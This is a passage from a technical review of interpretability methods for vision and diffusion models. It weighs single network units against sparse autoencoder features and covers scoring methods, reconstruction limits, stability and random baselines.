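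In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) scored features by how well a description predicts their activations. They divided each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and had a model caption every square. A language model then described what the squares that activate a feature have in common, and used this description to predict the feature's activation in other pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

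Across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision network and dataset, the average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. These scores were not closely related to the MonoSemanticity score or to the usual measures of an SAE's structure, so an SAE that scores well on one measure may score poorly on another. The captions lose visual detail, which could lower the correlations. A survey of 16 people supported the method, with a correlation of 0.62 between human and automatic scores (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but it covered only two features and 14 usable pictures.

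Some researchers now skip single units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which compares how easily people can interpret different vision models, uses sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to avoid polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. It describes an earlier human test that could be used for single units or SAE features. People see some pictures that activate a unit or feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new pictures activates it strongly. This tests whether they can predict what activates it, without requiring them to agree on a name for it.

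### Features in diffusion models

In a diffusion model, researchers can train an SAE on the text encoder, which processes the prompt, or on the network that removes the noise. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. The method strengthens one feature in the processed prompt and pushes the model away from that feature in the part of the calculation that represents what to avoid. This is closer to rewording the prompt than to switching on door units in a GAN, because it doesn't change the layers that make the picture.

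*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* describes earlier studies that found highly interpretable features in the blocks where the prompt influences the picture, and others that used features to make a model unlearn a concept. Activations change from one denoising step to the next, so a feature may not mean the same thing at every step. *TIDE* (2025) adapts sparse autoencoders to this change in diffusion transformers, and *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) does the same for the older convolutional design.

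It is hard to tell how much these features improve on single units. The 23 neurons for Van Gogh's style were not specific to it, but researchers chose them with a different method and measured them on different concepts than those used in the SAE studies. A fair test would switch off a channel and a learned feature for the same concept in the same model, then compare how much of the concept disappears and how much else changes.

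### Objections to learned features

An SAE describes only part of what a layer contains. In Pach and colleagues' last-layer experiment with *K* = 20, the reconstruction accounted for 66.8% of the variance in CLIP's activations. Allowing 50 active features raised this to 74.9%, and allowing only one lowered it to 31.3%, but fewer active features gave higher MonoSemanticity scores. Replacing a layer's output with the reconstruction therefore changes the network even if no feature is altered. Because the decoder is linear, researchers can instead add just the shift (*α* − *z*<sub>k</sub>)*d*<sub>k</sub> to the original activations. This keeps the reconstruction error out of the intervention, but the third of the variance that the SAE missed remains unexplained.

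A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. TopK, the fourth, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. SAEs can therefore miss rare features, and how many they miss depends on the design, but this doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

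SAEs trained on the same activations can also learn different features. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found SAEs to be highly sensitive to their starting weights and settings. Units don't have this problem within a given network, since everyone who examines unit 150 of VGG-16 examines the same filter. One possible remedy is to make SAEs more stable, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to do for large vision models in *Archetypal SAE*.

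The most serious objection concerns baselines. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These restricted versions came close to fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
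| Targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the restrictions is looser than "random" suggests, because each direction can move as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or higher. Such a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A high score for this version therefore doesn't mean that random directions are good enough. The experiments also don't include vision models, and training clearly mattered in Klotz and colleagues' picture edits. But the experiments do show that a high interpretability score means little without a baseline, and the original units should be one of the baselines.

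### Where single units are enough

A single unit is enough when the aim is to find something that works and its effect can be measured directly. In StyleGAN2, one channel can control grey hair with few side effects, whether or not other channels could do the same. A single unit can also be enough to show what a classifier depends on. Removing the bed unit showed that the classifier used it to recognise youth hostels, and this result would stand even if the unit also responded to other objects.

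Units are also a sensible first choice in convolutional networks with ReLU, where the rotation tests show that they match concepts much better than random directions do. Using them requires no extra training, whereas Pach and colleagues trained each SAE for 100,000 steps, with 4,096 activations per step.

Single units are a poor basis for claiming that a network lacks a concept. A layer without a unit for boats may still represent them with a combination of units, as in the four-unit example, and switching off the unit that best matches boats may leave most of that combination in place. In the main stream of a transformer, it is better to start with directions, either fitted to labelled pictures or learned by an SAE, and to test them by intervention, as with units.
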